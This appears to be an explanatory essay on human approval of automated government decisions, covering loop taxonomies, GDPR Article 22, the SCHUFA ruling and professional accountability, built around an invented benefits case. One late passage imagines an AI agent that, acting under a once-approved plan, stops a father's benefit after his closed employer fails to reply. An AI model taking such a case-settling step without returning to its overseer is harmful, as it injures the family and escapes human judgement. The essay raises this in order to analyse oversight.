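# Human Approval and Automated Decisions: Professional Accountability and the Legitimacy of Governance

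## The argument and the terms it uses

Public agencies, courts and hospitals use software to help decide who keeps a benefit, who waits for trial in jail and who gets treatment. Some of this software proposes an outcome for a person to approve or reject, while other software decides the case and acts before anyone has read the file. Lawyers, political theorists and scholars of public administration disagree about whether that difference affects an authority's right to decide at all. One argument is that it does, because someone must answer for power over people, and automation weakens the professionals who fill that role.

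### One family, two versions

In an invented case, a couple with two children receives a monthly housing benefit. The benefits office runs software that compares families' declarations with tax authority records, and in March it correctly finds that the father's income for the quarter was well above the limit. His employer had closed in January and paid him three months' wages at once, and he has earned nothing since. Under the rules, the office must stop the benefit when income passes the limit, unless stopping it would be unreasonable in the family's circumstances.

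In one version of the story, the software shows an officer a proposal to stop the payment from April. The officer signs, the payment stops and a letter goes out. In the other version, the software stops the payment and sends the letter without an officer. The data and the rule are the same in both versions, and the family is left short of the same amount for rent.

The *decision* is the act that settles whether the family's benefit continues or stops. A *recommendation* proposes a decision and changes nothing for the family until someone adopts it. *Execution* is carrying out the decision, such as blocking the payment or sending the letter. Where the officer signs, the software is a recommender system, which proposes a decision that a person must approve (the term also covers a different kind of software, which ranks films or posts for users). Where the software acts alone, the family gets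 a fully automated decision, which takes effect without a person having judged the individual case.

The word "unreasonable" in the rule creates *discretion*, the room that rules leave for the decision-maker's own judgement. An officer who telephoned the father would learn that the job had gone, and could keep the benefit running. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, treats discretion as a concept with many sides. Having permission to judge is different from having the chance to do so. An officer with two hundred files to clear by Friday has the permission but may not have time to telephone the father.

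People who write about automation usually describe the human role in relation to a "loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human *in the loop* as an individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. The officer who signs is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the software stop payments all day, and who can halt it, is *on the loop*. If nobody reviews or watches, humans are *out of the loop*. Crootof and colleagues' definition covers anyone able to change or approve an individual decision, so it counts many supervisors as in the loop. Separating the two roles is more useful for establishing who judged this family's case. Other definitions are even broader. *AI under supervision* (2024), from HIIG, a German institute for research on the internet and society, includes people who clean a system's training data and will never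 hear of the family.

Crootof and colleagues also deliberately do not require the human to be effective, so an officer who signs everything unread is in the loop by their definition. That suits their purpose, since they study laws that put people into automated processes without making sure those people can do anything useful there. An argument about who answers for a decision needs a further term, *nominal approval*, meaning a sign-off by someone who did not judge the case. Legal tests for automation make their own distinctions here, but the family cannot tell from a signature on the April letter whether anyone thought about them.

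### The right to decide, and the belief in it

*Legitimacy* is what gives an authority the right to decide for those it governs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two uses of the word. In the descriptive use, which comes mainly from the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority. In the normative use, a regime must meet some standard of justification, and people's belief in its authority is not enough.

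We can ask whether the benefits office has the right to stop a family's income in this way, and whether people think it has. Surveys and experiments can answer only the second question, which concerns *perceived legitimacy*. The answers can differ, since people may trust a system that nobody could justify to them or resent an office that behaved properly. Survey evidence still has some bearing on the first question, which is moral. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argued that power is legitimate because it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is a stronger condition than their approving of it.

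Legitimacy is also different from making correct decisions. John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. A benefits office that wrongs one family keeps its authority over everyone else. An impostor would still have no authority even if he paid every family the correct amount.

*Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019), which takes the European Union as its example, sets out three sources of legitimacy that could give the office its right. "Input" legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them. "Output" legitimacy comes from policies that work. "Throughput" legitimacy comes from the quality of the process in between, which depends on whether policy-makers are accountable and the process is transparent, inclusive and open. For the family, input is the election of the parliament that passed the housing rule, and output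 is the office stopping the payments it should stop and no others. Throughput is whether they get reasons, a chance to mention the closed factory, and someone who has to listen.

The complaint about automation is mostly about procedure. If software that acts alone makes no more mistakes than the officer did, people who care only about results have no reason to object to it. People who think fair procedure matters in its own right can still object, even if the software outperforms every officer.

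### How the officials disappeared

The best early account of the change is a Dutch study, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002). It starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucrats", which refers to public employees who deal with citizens in person and have substantial discretion over the benefits and sanctions those citizens receive. Such officials once handled Dutch student grants. They knew most of their students, sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts.

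Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 removed this approval step. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the "system-level" bureaucracy they expected next, students enter their own data and the remaining staff design systems, manage them or answer questions about them. In about twenty years, one office had moved from having an officer sign each decision to having software act alone. Bovens and Zouridis remark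 that nobody ever explicitly debated whether the change was desirable.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. After 1990 a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency's computers sent out a fixed fine, with no judge and no human intervention unless the driver appealed. The new law also removed the chance of a reduction for drivers who could prove that a traffic sign was missing.

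The old officials could be arbitrary, so this argument should not be read as nostalgia for them. They had granted a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department once decided that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis report Groothuis and Svensson's finding that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors came where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too much, so partial automation may have been the worst arrangement.

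Bovens and Zouridis worried that discretion had moved to system designers, who settled the meaning of a vague term once for everybody. The designers of the grants system, for example, built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later refused to accept. Bovens and Zouridis also thought that a system too rigid to take account of circumstances becomes arbitrary in a new way, and that this undermined the legitimacy of governance.

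In 2008 Citron's *Technological Due Process* brought the problem into American law. American agencies had to give people notice and a hearing when deciding individual cases, and had to let the public comment before making general rules. Citron argued that automated systems do both jobs at once without the safeguards of either. A programmer who turns a benefits rule into code can change the rule without anyone noticing, and the system then applies the changed version to thousands of people. Her example is a federal rule that limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions, and a programmer may well be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

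Her main case was Colorado, which launched a new benefits system in September 2004. By April 2007 programmers had written more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it, and it had produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent.

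In Colorado, eligibility workers reviewed the system's proposals and issued the final decisions, as workers did in Texas and California, where similar systems also failed. Citron concluded that such workers made little difference in practice, because people tend to trust a computer's output. Sometimes the workers had nothing to review. In 2005, Florida accepted benefit applications only through an online form, which had no option for relatives claiming on behalf of a child, though state law gave them that right. This omission in effect denied their claims, and no worker could overrule the denial.

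Citron's 2008 argument was about due process. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue explicitly that automation can undermine agencies' legitimacy. Agencies owe their authority to their expertise and nimbleness, they argue, so an agency that loses these qualities through automation undermines the case for its own existence. They support adopting the technology, but only where it strengthens the grounds of agencies' authority.

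### Why judges, doctors and journalists belong here

Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to agencies that handle large numbers of similar cases under detailed law. They excluded teachers, health workers and judges, whom Lipsky's term had covered. The argument about automation and legitimacy applies to *professionals* in general. A professional holds a licence or an appointment to exercise trained judgement for others, under duties that take precedence over an employer's orders.

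Judges and officials clearly take part in governance, since a court can send someone to prison and an agency can cut off a family's income, both in the public's name. Doctors don't hold public office in this sense, but they control who gets treatment and often who gets public money, because a claim for sickness or disability benefit usually depends on a medical finding. If the father had stopped work because of his back, a doctor's certificate might have mattered more than anything the benefits officer did.

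Journalists are the exception among the groups in this argument. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* describes a governing organisation as one that issues directives and normally enforces them, and a newspaper does neither. The argument includes the press because it holds the others to account. One of Colorado's incorrect rules denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that no law authorised. The *Denver Post* reported on the problem in May 2005. According to Citron, the state took two years to fix it. Reporters could raise the problem publicly but could not force anyone to act on it, and the argument credits them with roughly that much power.

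### The five premises

The argument combines these lines of work and goes further than any of them. It runs as follows.

1. Power over people is legitimate only if others can make someone answer for its use.
2. Where a decision takes judgement, the one who answers must be the person who judged.
3. When a system executes a decision without review, there is no such person.
4. Someone who approves a system's proposal counts as that person only if they judge the case themselves.
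5. Automation leaves professionals judging less.

Therefore automation costs legitimacy, even where accuracy does not fall.

In the first premise, "answer" refers to accountability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The second premise covers only decisions that take judgement. Issuing a fixed fine for driving fifteen kilometres an hour over the limit may take none once a camera has recorded the speed, in which case the argument does not count against automating it. The family's case does take judgement, because the decision depends on what counts as "unreasonable".

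The third premise covers the version in which the software acts alone. The software's designers judged how to treat families of a certain type, but they did not judge this family. The fourth premise covers the version with the officer and distinguishes two cases. If she looked into the father's income and decided that stopping the benefit was reasonable, the family has someone to hold to account, even if she was wrong. If she signed the decision without reading it, the family is in the same position as if there had been no officer.

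Unlike the others, the fifth premise is an empirical claim about what happens to officials, judges, doctors and editors when such systems arrive. It also extends the argument from single cases to institutions. The first premise sets a condition that each use of power either meets or fails, while the conclusion is about a loss that can be large or small. The fifth premise connects the two because the less professionals judge, the larger the share of an authority's decisions that nobody can answer for in the required way.

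None of the five premises is about accuracy, so the conclusion holds even if a system makes no more mistakes than people do. The argument depends most on the second premise, which Bovens and Zouridis would not accept. They agreed that the administration must always be able to say why the law and its application are just. But they thought that a large welfare state could no longer do this in each case, and they looked instead to parliamentary supervision of the systems, hardship clauses and public access to the code.

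## Where recommending ends and deciding begins

The officer's signature on the April letter doesn't show whether she judged the case, or whether she could have continued the payment if she had. Legislators who want stricter rules for automated decisions than for human ones have to say what a person must do before a decision counts as hers, and they have given quite different answers.

### What the person can change

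*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes the most exact attempt to sort the possibilities. It borrows the *oracle machine* from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. An oracle machine runs a fixed program that pauses at certain points and writes a question on a tape. Something outside the machine, the "oracle", replaces the question with an answer, and the program continues. The paper puts a person in the oracle's place. The program stands for everything about a procedure that its designers fixed in advance, and the person supplies judgement wherever the program pauses for it.

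Many of these pauses make no difference, because the program may ignore the answer or reach the same result by another path. Chiodo and colleagues therefore define a *real query* as one where the computation can branch and at least two branches have different sets of possible outputs. The person may also answer any query with an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output, but this option alone does not make a query real.

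Counting real queries gives three setups with a person in them:

- In *trivial monitoring* the program pauses for the person, but none of the queries is real. She can let it finish or halt it. In mathematical terms the machine computes a total function, so its output depends on the input alone.
- In *endpoint action* the program asks exactly one real query and then halts, and her answer is the output. This corresponds to a "many-one reduction".
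- In *involved interaction* the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit set beforehand, and computes between the answers. This corresponds to a "Turing reduction".

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject one proposed route is doing a trivial form of monitoring, while a driver who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver works out the trip with the planner, including when to leave, how many stops to make and which kinds of road to use.

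In the benefits office, trivial monitoring would be a screen showing "stop from April" above buttons to proceed or halt. With an endpoint action, the officer would see the father's records and choose whether to stop, reduce or continue the payment. With involved interaction, the software might prompt her to check whether the employer is still trading, wait while she telephoned, and then recalculate the father's income over the whole year.

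The benefits case also exposes a weakness in the scheme. A driver who halts the route planner has no route, but when the officer halts the software, the payment continues, which is the outcome the family wants. Chiodo and colleagues would still class the officer as monitoring trivially, because they don't count halting as a possible outcome. In government, halting a process usually produces an outcome for somebody, so a veto alone can amount to a decision.

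A more basic limit is that a query counts as real if its answer *could* change the outcome. An officer who may choose freely among three outcomes but always picks the first without looking still performs an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues recognize that people do not behave like abstract oracles. They note that twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (over a million) options, but that people can manage only the questions. They also warn that a machine may collect a person's answers and then ignore them, so nobody can identify the setup just by looking at the screen.

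The formal test is still useful for ruling people out as decision-makers. If nothing the officer does can change what happens to the family, she did not decide, whatever the letter says. If she can change it, we still need to know whether she judged the case.

### Does explaining a system blur responsibility for it?

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each real query gives a person a question they can understand, and so some idea of what the machine is doing at that point. This replaces one large black box with a chain of smaller ones. But they argue that it also unavoidably makes responsibility harder to attribute. When the person takes a single action at the end, it is fairly easy to say what they contributed. After many exchanges, each answer has shaped the next question, and even a full record may not show which answer, or which stretch of computation, led to the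 harm.

This claim rests on an informal argument about causes that are hard to separate, not on a proof from the formal definitions. A partial reply is that the machine is deterministic apart from the person's answers, so an investigator could rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. The rerun would be imperfect evidence, because the person might also have answered the later questions differently, but investigators face the same difficulty with any committee.

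The trade-off also concerns only whose input caused the result, not accountability in the sense of the first premise. An officer who worked through twelve questions with the software may not know which answer decided the outcome, but she can still say why she thought it reasonable to stop the payment. The simple setups can also make it easy to identify the wrong person, such as someone who could only press "proceed" and had little control. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against turning such people into a *moral crumple zone*, Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

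The trade-off is a stronger objection when different people answer the queries. Suppose a tax clerk confirms the income, a doctor confirms that the father can work, and the officer confirms the address. Although all three have used their judgment, no one has judged whether stopping the benefit is reasonable. The office therefore fails the second premise despite plenty of human involvement.

### The European ban and its exceptions

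The best-known legal line between recommending and deciding is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that this right amounts to a prohibition in principle, so a person does not have to invoke it for the decision to be unlawful.

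A fully automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include at least the same rights. Rules on sensitive data, such as health data, are stricter. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

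For the couple with the housing benefit, the contract exception is irrelevant, and consent would be a poor basis when refusing it might leave them unable to pay the rent. An office that wanted to stop payments without an officer would need a law that authorises it. Article 22 therefore allows the second version of the story only if a legislature openly permits it, and it then guarantees human involvement after the decision instead of before it. The father could tell someone about the closed factory, but by then the April payment might already have stopped.

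The first version, with the officer, falls outside these rules if her involvement means the decision no longer rests "solely" on the software. Chiodo and colleagues read Article 22 as generally prohibiting trivial monitoring for decisions of this weight. They say people currently understand the "meaningful" oversight called for in official guidance from 2018 as an action at the end of the process. Organisations therefore have an incentive to put a person there, since doing so can free them from the ban, the safeguards and the duty to explain.

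### How a credit score became a decision

The line between recommending and deciding was tested in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that claimed it made no decisions itself. SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics, and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong.

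SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, and said its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's state data protection authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision, given that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

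In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the CJEU considered the three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by itself. On effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays such a determining role.

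The judges also worried that two organisations could each carry out part of an automated decision without either owing the person affected the explanation that Article 22 is meant to secure. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could not get one from the bank either, since banks generally do not have that information.

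The ruling means that SCHUFA may not produce such scores for such uses unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

The ruling closes the gap, but it is a poor test of whether anyone judged the case. The CJEU relied on how often refusals followed bad scores rather than on what the bank's staff did before refusing. One loan officer might read every file, phone applicants and still agree with the score 97 times out of 100 because the score is reliable. Another might agree every time without opening a file. Outcome statistics can't tell these two officers apart, and a high rate of agreement would count against both. Later evidence on how reviewers behave can help distinguish them.

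Whether SCHUFA has made a decision also seems to depend on how its customers use the score. If one bank treats the score as a cut-off and another treats it as one consideration among ten, SCHUFA has decided in the first bank's cases and perhaps not in the second's, although it did the same calculation for both. This is awkward for SCHUFA, but it fits the idea that the line between recommending and deciding depends on what people do with a proposal. Chiodo and colleagues read the case in a similar way, describing the scoring system as a weak endpoint action that the court treated as trivial monitoring.

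### A reform without a settled text

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. That would considerably widen the first of the three exceptions, because a human could make nearly any decision about a loan or a job, given enough time and staff.

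AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality. EDRi policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal argues in Vorniceanu's *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that if the design of a service determines what is "necessary", a company can justify automation by building a business that depends on it.

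Some who wanted more automation were also unhappy. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), an April lobbying letter in the German parliament's register, warned that it was unclear whether companies would still have to consider human decision-making as an alternative. Its sender feared that data protection authorities would keep interpreting Article 22 as they do now.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, backed away from the Commission's idea early. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. The April letter says that the second compromise reworded the article but left it practically indistinguishable from current law. By June the governments had moved on to other disputes. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) lists the open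 issues as trade secrets, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents.

On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating mandate (ST 14756/2026). Neither White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, nor the summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, mentions any change to Article 22, though both cover the other GDPR amendments. This is consistent with a text that stays close to current law, but omission from two short summaries is weak evidence of the exact wording. Negotiations on the final law cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports should happen in February 2027. For now, the existing Article 22 applies, as the CJEU interpreted it.

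### Other places to draw the line

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The phrase generally means involvement by someone with the authority, competence, time and information to change the outcome. The Act defines it less fully but requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, which is close to the question in SCHUFA. Under the older law, the British data regulator had already advised that a reviewer must weigh the system's recommendation against other factors and be able to go against it, and that token involvement is not enough.

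The Act describes a real reviewer better, but it also makes it less important whether a decision has one at the start. It lifts the general ban on automated decisions except where they use sensitive data, so a British organisation no longer needs to fit most automated decisions into one of the three European exceptions. It must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it.

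California's privacy regulations of September 2025 are more specific about the reviewer. They cover businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Under that wording, the officer who had not read the file would not count, however senior she was, but a regulator would still need a way to find out that she had not read it.

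German administrative law limits automation by type of decision. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. This resembles the limit on the second premise, but German lawyers use "discretion" more narrowly than political scientists do. A vague word like "unreasonable", whose meaning the courts can review in full, does not necessarily give the authority discretion in the German legal sense. A case that plainly requires judgement could therefore still qualify for full automation.

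Germany has a separate, looser rule for social benefits. An authority may automate the whole decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, but it must take account of significant facts the person supplies that the automated procedure would miss. If the father wrote in about the factory, the authority would have to consider it, whether through an official or through software. But he might not know that the factory mattered, and then his case might never be referred to an official.

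Canada's federal government bases its requirements for human involvement on what is at stake. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them, so an agency cannot avoid the directive by having an official sign off on the system's output. Agencies assess each system's likely effects and assign it one of four impact levels. At the lower two levels the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at the upper two a human must make the final decision. Under this approach, the authority does not have to argue about what counts as judgement. However, an official who signs everything can formally satisfy the requirement for a human decision, so the problem of nominal approval returns at the levels where the harm is greatest.

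The EU's AI Act instead regulates how providers build systems. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while these are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. Chiodo and colleagues infer from the word "effectively" that trivial monitoring is insufficient. That may be right, since the power to disregard an output goes beyond the power to halt. But the list doesn't require a person to judge each case, and a supervisor on the loop who watched hundreds of benefit decisions a day could have all these abilities.

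These duties do not apply yet. Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to a law that postpones them. *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Arrangements that blur the line

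Offices usually vary the simple arrangement in which one officer receives one file with one proposal. The variations matter because an authority using any of them can truthfully say that a human is involved. A useful test is to pick one affected person, such as the father, and ask who considered his circumstances before the outcome took effect.

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine multi-stage processes in which software determines which cases reach a person. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 applications for emergency rent money. The software rejects 600 as ineligible, and officers carefully read and decide the other 400. The 600 rejected applicants have had a fully automated decision, regardless of how well the officers handle the rest.

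A ranking is harder to classify than a rejection. Software that only ranks the 1,000 applications refuses nobody, but if the officers have time to read only the first 400 before the money runs out on Friday, the applicant in 700th place loses as surely as one the software rejected. The SCHUFA reasoning supports treating the two applicants alike, because the ranking plays the determining role for the one in 700th place, even though an officer would have read the file if she had reached it.

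Some offices could let software grant claims and send every proposed refusal to an officer. This compromise is attractive because it gives a human judgement to the people who lose, and those who win are unlikely to want one. It works less well when a grant can be too small. A family that receives 300 euros a month instead of 450 has in effect been refused 150, and no officer has seen the case. It also works badly when the good is scarce, as with public housing, because giving the last flat to one family means refusing it to another. The office would then have to send partial awards and decisions between close competitors to an officer too, which removes much of the saving.

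An officer with two hundred files and a 35-hour week has about ten minutes for each, enough to read most of them and make a few telephone calls. Suppose the software instead lets her approve all two hundred as a batch, with a single button. She studies ten files closely, finds no mistakes and approves the lot. Checking a sample is a sensible way to assess a procedure, so she can answer for the ten and explain why she trusted the software with the rest. But she cannot tell the father why stopping his benefit was reasonable unless his file was among the ten.

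Her answer might be good enough for two hundred fixed speeding fines, but when the two hundred decisions are about what is "unreasonable", she is acting more like the system's designers, who approve a way of treating a type of case. Her approval of the other 190 is nominal, and it would have been more honest to record that she had approved the batch.

**A veto that lapses** is trivial monitoring with a deadline. For example, the software gives notice that a payment will stop in fourteen days unless an officer objects. If she doesn't object, the payment stops, and the record doesn't show whether she read the file and agreed or was on holiday.

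An automated system can leave its human supervisor almost no time to intervene. Chiodo and colleagues describe a fatal crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car was driving itself with an employee at the wheel to take over if needed. The system detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, failed to classify her correctly for most of that time, and first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee, who had allegedly been watching a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and was held both criminally and civilly liable. Even an attentive driver could have done almost nothing in response to the warning, although she might have seen the pedestrian herself.

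Reversing the default helps more than lengthening the period, which helps only if somebody uses the extra time. If the payment continues unless an officer confirms within fourteen days that it should stop, the family loses no money if she doesn't respond, and the office has a reason to make sure someone opens the file.

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the last. An officer might approve, just once, a reasonable-sounding plan under which the agent checks two hundred families' incomes, writes to employers where the figures look wrong, and stops payments where nothing justifies continuing them. Three days later the agent writes to one father's employer, gets no reply because the factory closed in January, treats the missing reply as a failure to justify the income, and stops the benefit.

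The officer's approval was real because she could have changed the plan, which would have altered what happened to many families. But nobody knew about the unanswered letter when she approved the plan, so she cannot have judged what it meant. The three setups also do not describe this arrangement well. Her one real query comes at the beginning, whereas an endpoint action has its one real query at the end and an involved interaction has several.

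How much the officer's approval covers depends on how much the plan left open. If the plan had said "if an employer does not reply, continue the payment and refer the case to me", she would have made that decision in advance for every such case. If the plan doesn't say what to do, the agent decides. If the office wants her to answer for the result, it would have to make the agent come back to her before any step that settles a family's case, and give her enough time to find out why the employer had not replied.

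## What it means for a professional to answer for a decision

If the agent checks with the officer before it stops a family's payment, she has a chance to judge the father's case. To answer for that judgement, she also needs to answer to someone who can ask why she stopped the payment and do something about it if her reasons are bad.

### An actor and a forum

Mark Bovens, who had earlier co-written the Dutch study of student grants, complains in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that people use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about government. He proposes a narrower definition, a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum* in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these elements is missing, Bovens does not count the relationship as accountability.

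Three more invented cases show how much the elements vary. A doctor certifies patients as fit for work without examining them, and a medical tribunal strikes her off. A judge rules that it was reasonable to stop the family's benefit, and an appeal court overturns her ruling. A newspaper editor publishes a story calling the father a benefit cheat, and prints a correction a week later.

| | Doctor | Judge | Editor |
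|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Disciplinary tribunal | Appeal court | The father, the readers, perhaps a press council |
| Obligation | Formal | Formal | Often informal |
| Explanation | In person, about each certificate | Written reasons, given before anyone appealed | A sentence or two |
| Questions | The tribunal questions her | The appeal judges test her reasons without calling her | The father can ask, and the editor can ignore him |
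| Judgement | Her work fell below professional standards | Her ruling was wrong | The story was false |
| Consequences | She loses her licence | The ruling falls and she keeps her post | Embarrassment, perhaps a lawsuit |

The doctor fits the definition completely. Bovens uses medical discipline to illustrate individual accountability because a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish how far an individual physician's work met the profession's standards.

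The judge is a less clear case, since the consequence falls on her ruling rather than on her. Bovens allows for this by counting a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence. Nobody questions her in person either, so the appeal court relies almost entirely on her written reasons. If she gave none, or signed reasons she had not thought through, the court would have none of her own reasoning to examine.

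The editor is the doubtful case. Bovens accepts that obligations can be informal and that bad publicity counts as a consequence. But he also requires an explanation directed at a specific forum that can debate and judge it, and he leaves open whether accountability to the public at large usually meets that requirement. A correction that says "an earlier article misstated the father's income" corrects the record without explaining why no reporter telephoned him. The correction alone is not accountability, but it would become so if a press council could demand the explanation and publish a ruling.

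Bovens's definition suits the press better as a forum for other people's conduct, because a forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to pressure the minister. The *Denver Post* was in much the same position when it reported on Colorado's unlawful income limits.

Some scholars would drop consequences from the definition of accountability, leaving explanation and debate. Bovens keeps consequences, but requires only that a sanction be possible. Without that possibility, he thinks, the actor is merely providing information.

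We also have to say which forum the professional answers to. Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds that a public body may face: political (voters, parliament), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (peers) and social (clients and interest groups). They apply different standards, so a hospital doctor who orders an expensive scan might satisfy her peers but not the auditor.

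### Cause, blame, money and openness

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability, and a system can provide some of them without the others.

The simplest sense of being responsible for an outcome is causing it, which is different from having to answer for it. The father's employer caused the jump in his income but does not have to explain it to the benefits office, while a minister may have to answer to parliament for a letter she has never seen.

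*Blame* is a verdict that someone was at fault. A forum may reach that verdict, but Bovens points out that forums often approve of the conduct they examine and sometimes reward it. People can also blame someone without a forum. The father's neighbours may blame the officer for years without giving her a chance to explain herself.

*Liability* is a duty to pay for harm. An insurer can compensate an injured patient without anyone explaining what went wrong, and a tribunal can strike off a doctor without the patient being paid anything. Even if the office repaid the missing rent money, which might be what the family most wanted, the father still wouldn't know why anyone had thought it reasonable to stop the benefit.

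*Transparency* gives a forum material to examine. Bovens calls open government an important prerequisite of accountability but not a sufficient one, because publishing something does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. He also distinguishes accountability, which concerns past conduct, from consultation beforehand. If the office invited claimants to comment on the design of the benefits software, they could participate in making policy, but the office would still have to answer later for what the software did.

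So even if an office published its code, kept perfect logs and ran a generous compensation fund, there might still be nobody obliged to justify the decision in the father's case.

### What a profession adds

The benefits officer is a professional in a limited sense. She holds a public appointment and must follow the law whatever her manager wants. The doctor's professional role has further features, and each one changes how the doctor answers for a decision.

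A professional's training lets her give her own reasons for a decision, beyond the output on the screen. The forum she answers to can also take away her licence, a sanction that follows her from job to job. A dismissed officer can apply for a job in the next town, but a doctor who has been struck off cannot practise there either. Bovens describes professional bodies as setting codes that bind every member and enforcing them through peer review. Peers can spot a weak explanation that a manager or a newspaper would accept, but they may also be lenient with a colleague because they could face the same review themselves.

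A professional's duty to the patient, client or public comes before their duty to the employer. In most public organisations, staff answer to their superiors, and the minister or director answers to outsiders on everyone's behalf. Bovens makes an exception for professional accountability, where individuals answer for their own work. This individual accountability also gives the doctor standing to refuse. If the hospital tells her to sign two hundred certificates by Friday, she can reply that her regulator would not accept it. The officer can protest about her two hundred files, but she has no outside body to cite in her support.

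Refusing a machine's recommendation can still be hard for someone who has the right to refuse it. National Magazine's *Keeping humans in the loop* reports a 2019 talk by the philosopher Pim Haselager, who imagined a judge having to explain, after a public outcry over a sentence, why she had not followed the machine's recommendation. He wanted organisations to settle what rights people have to reject a recommendation before introducing such tools into legal decisions. A legislature could give benefits officers this right without making them a licensed profession, so the argument depends more on the protections than on the professional title.

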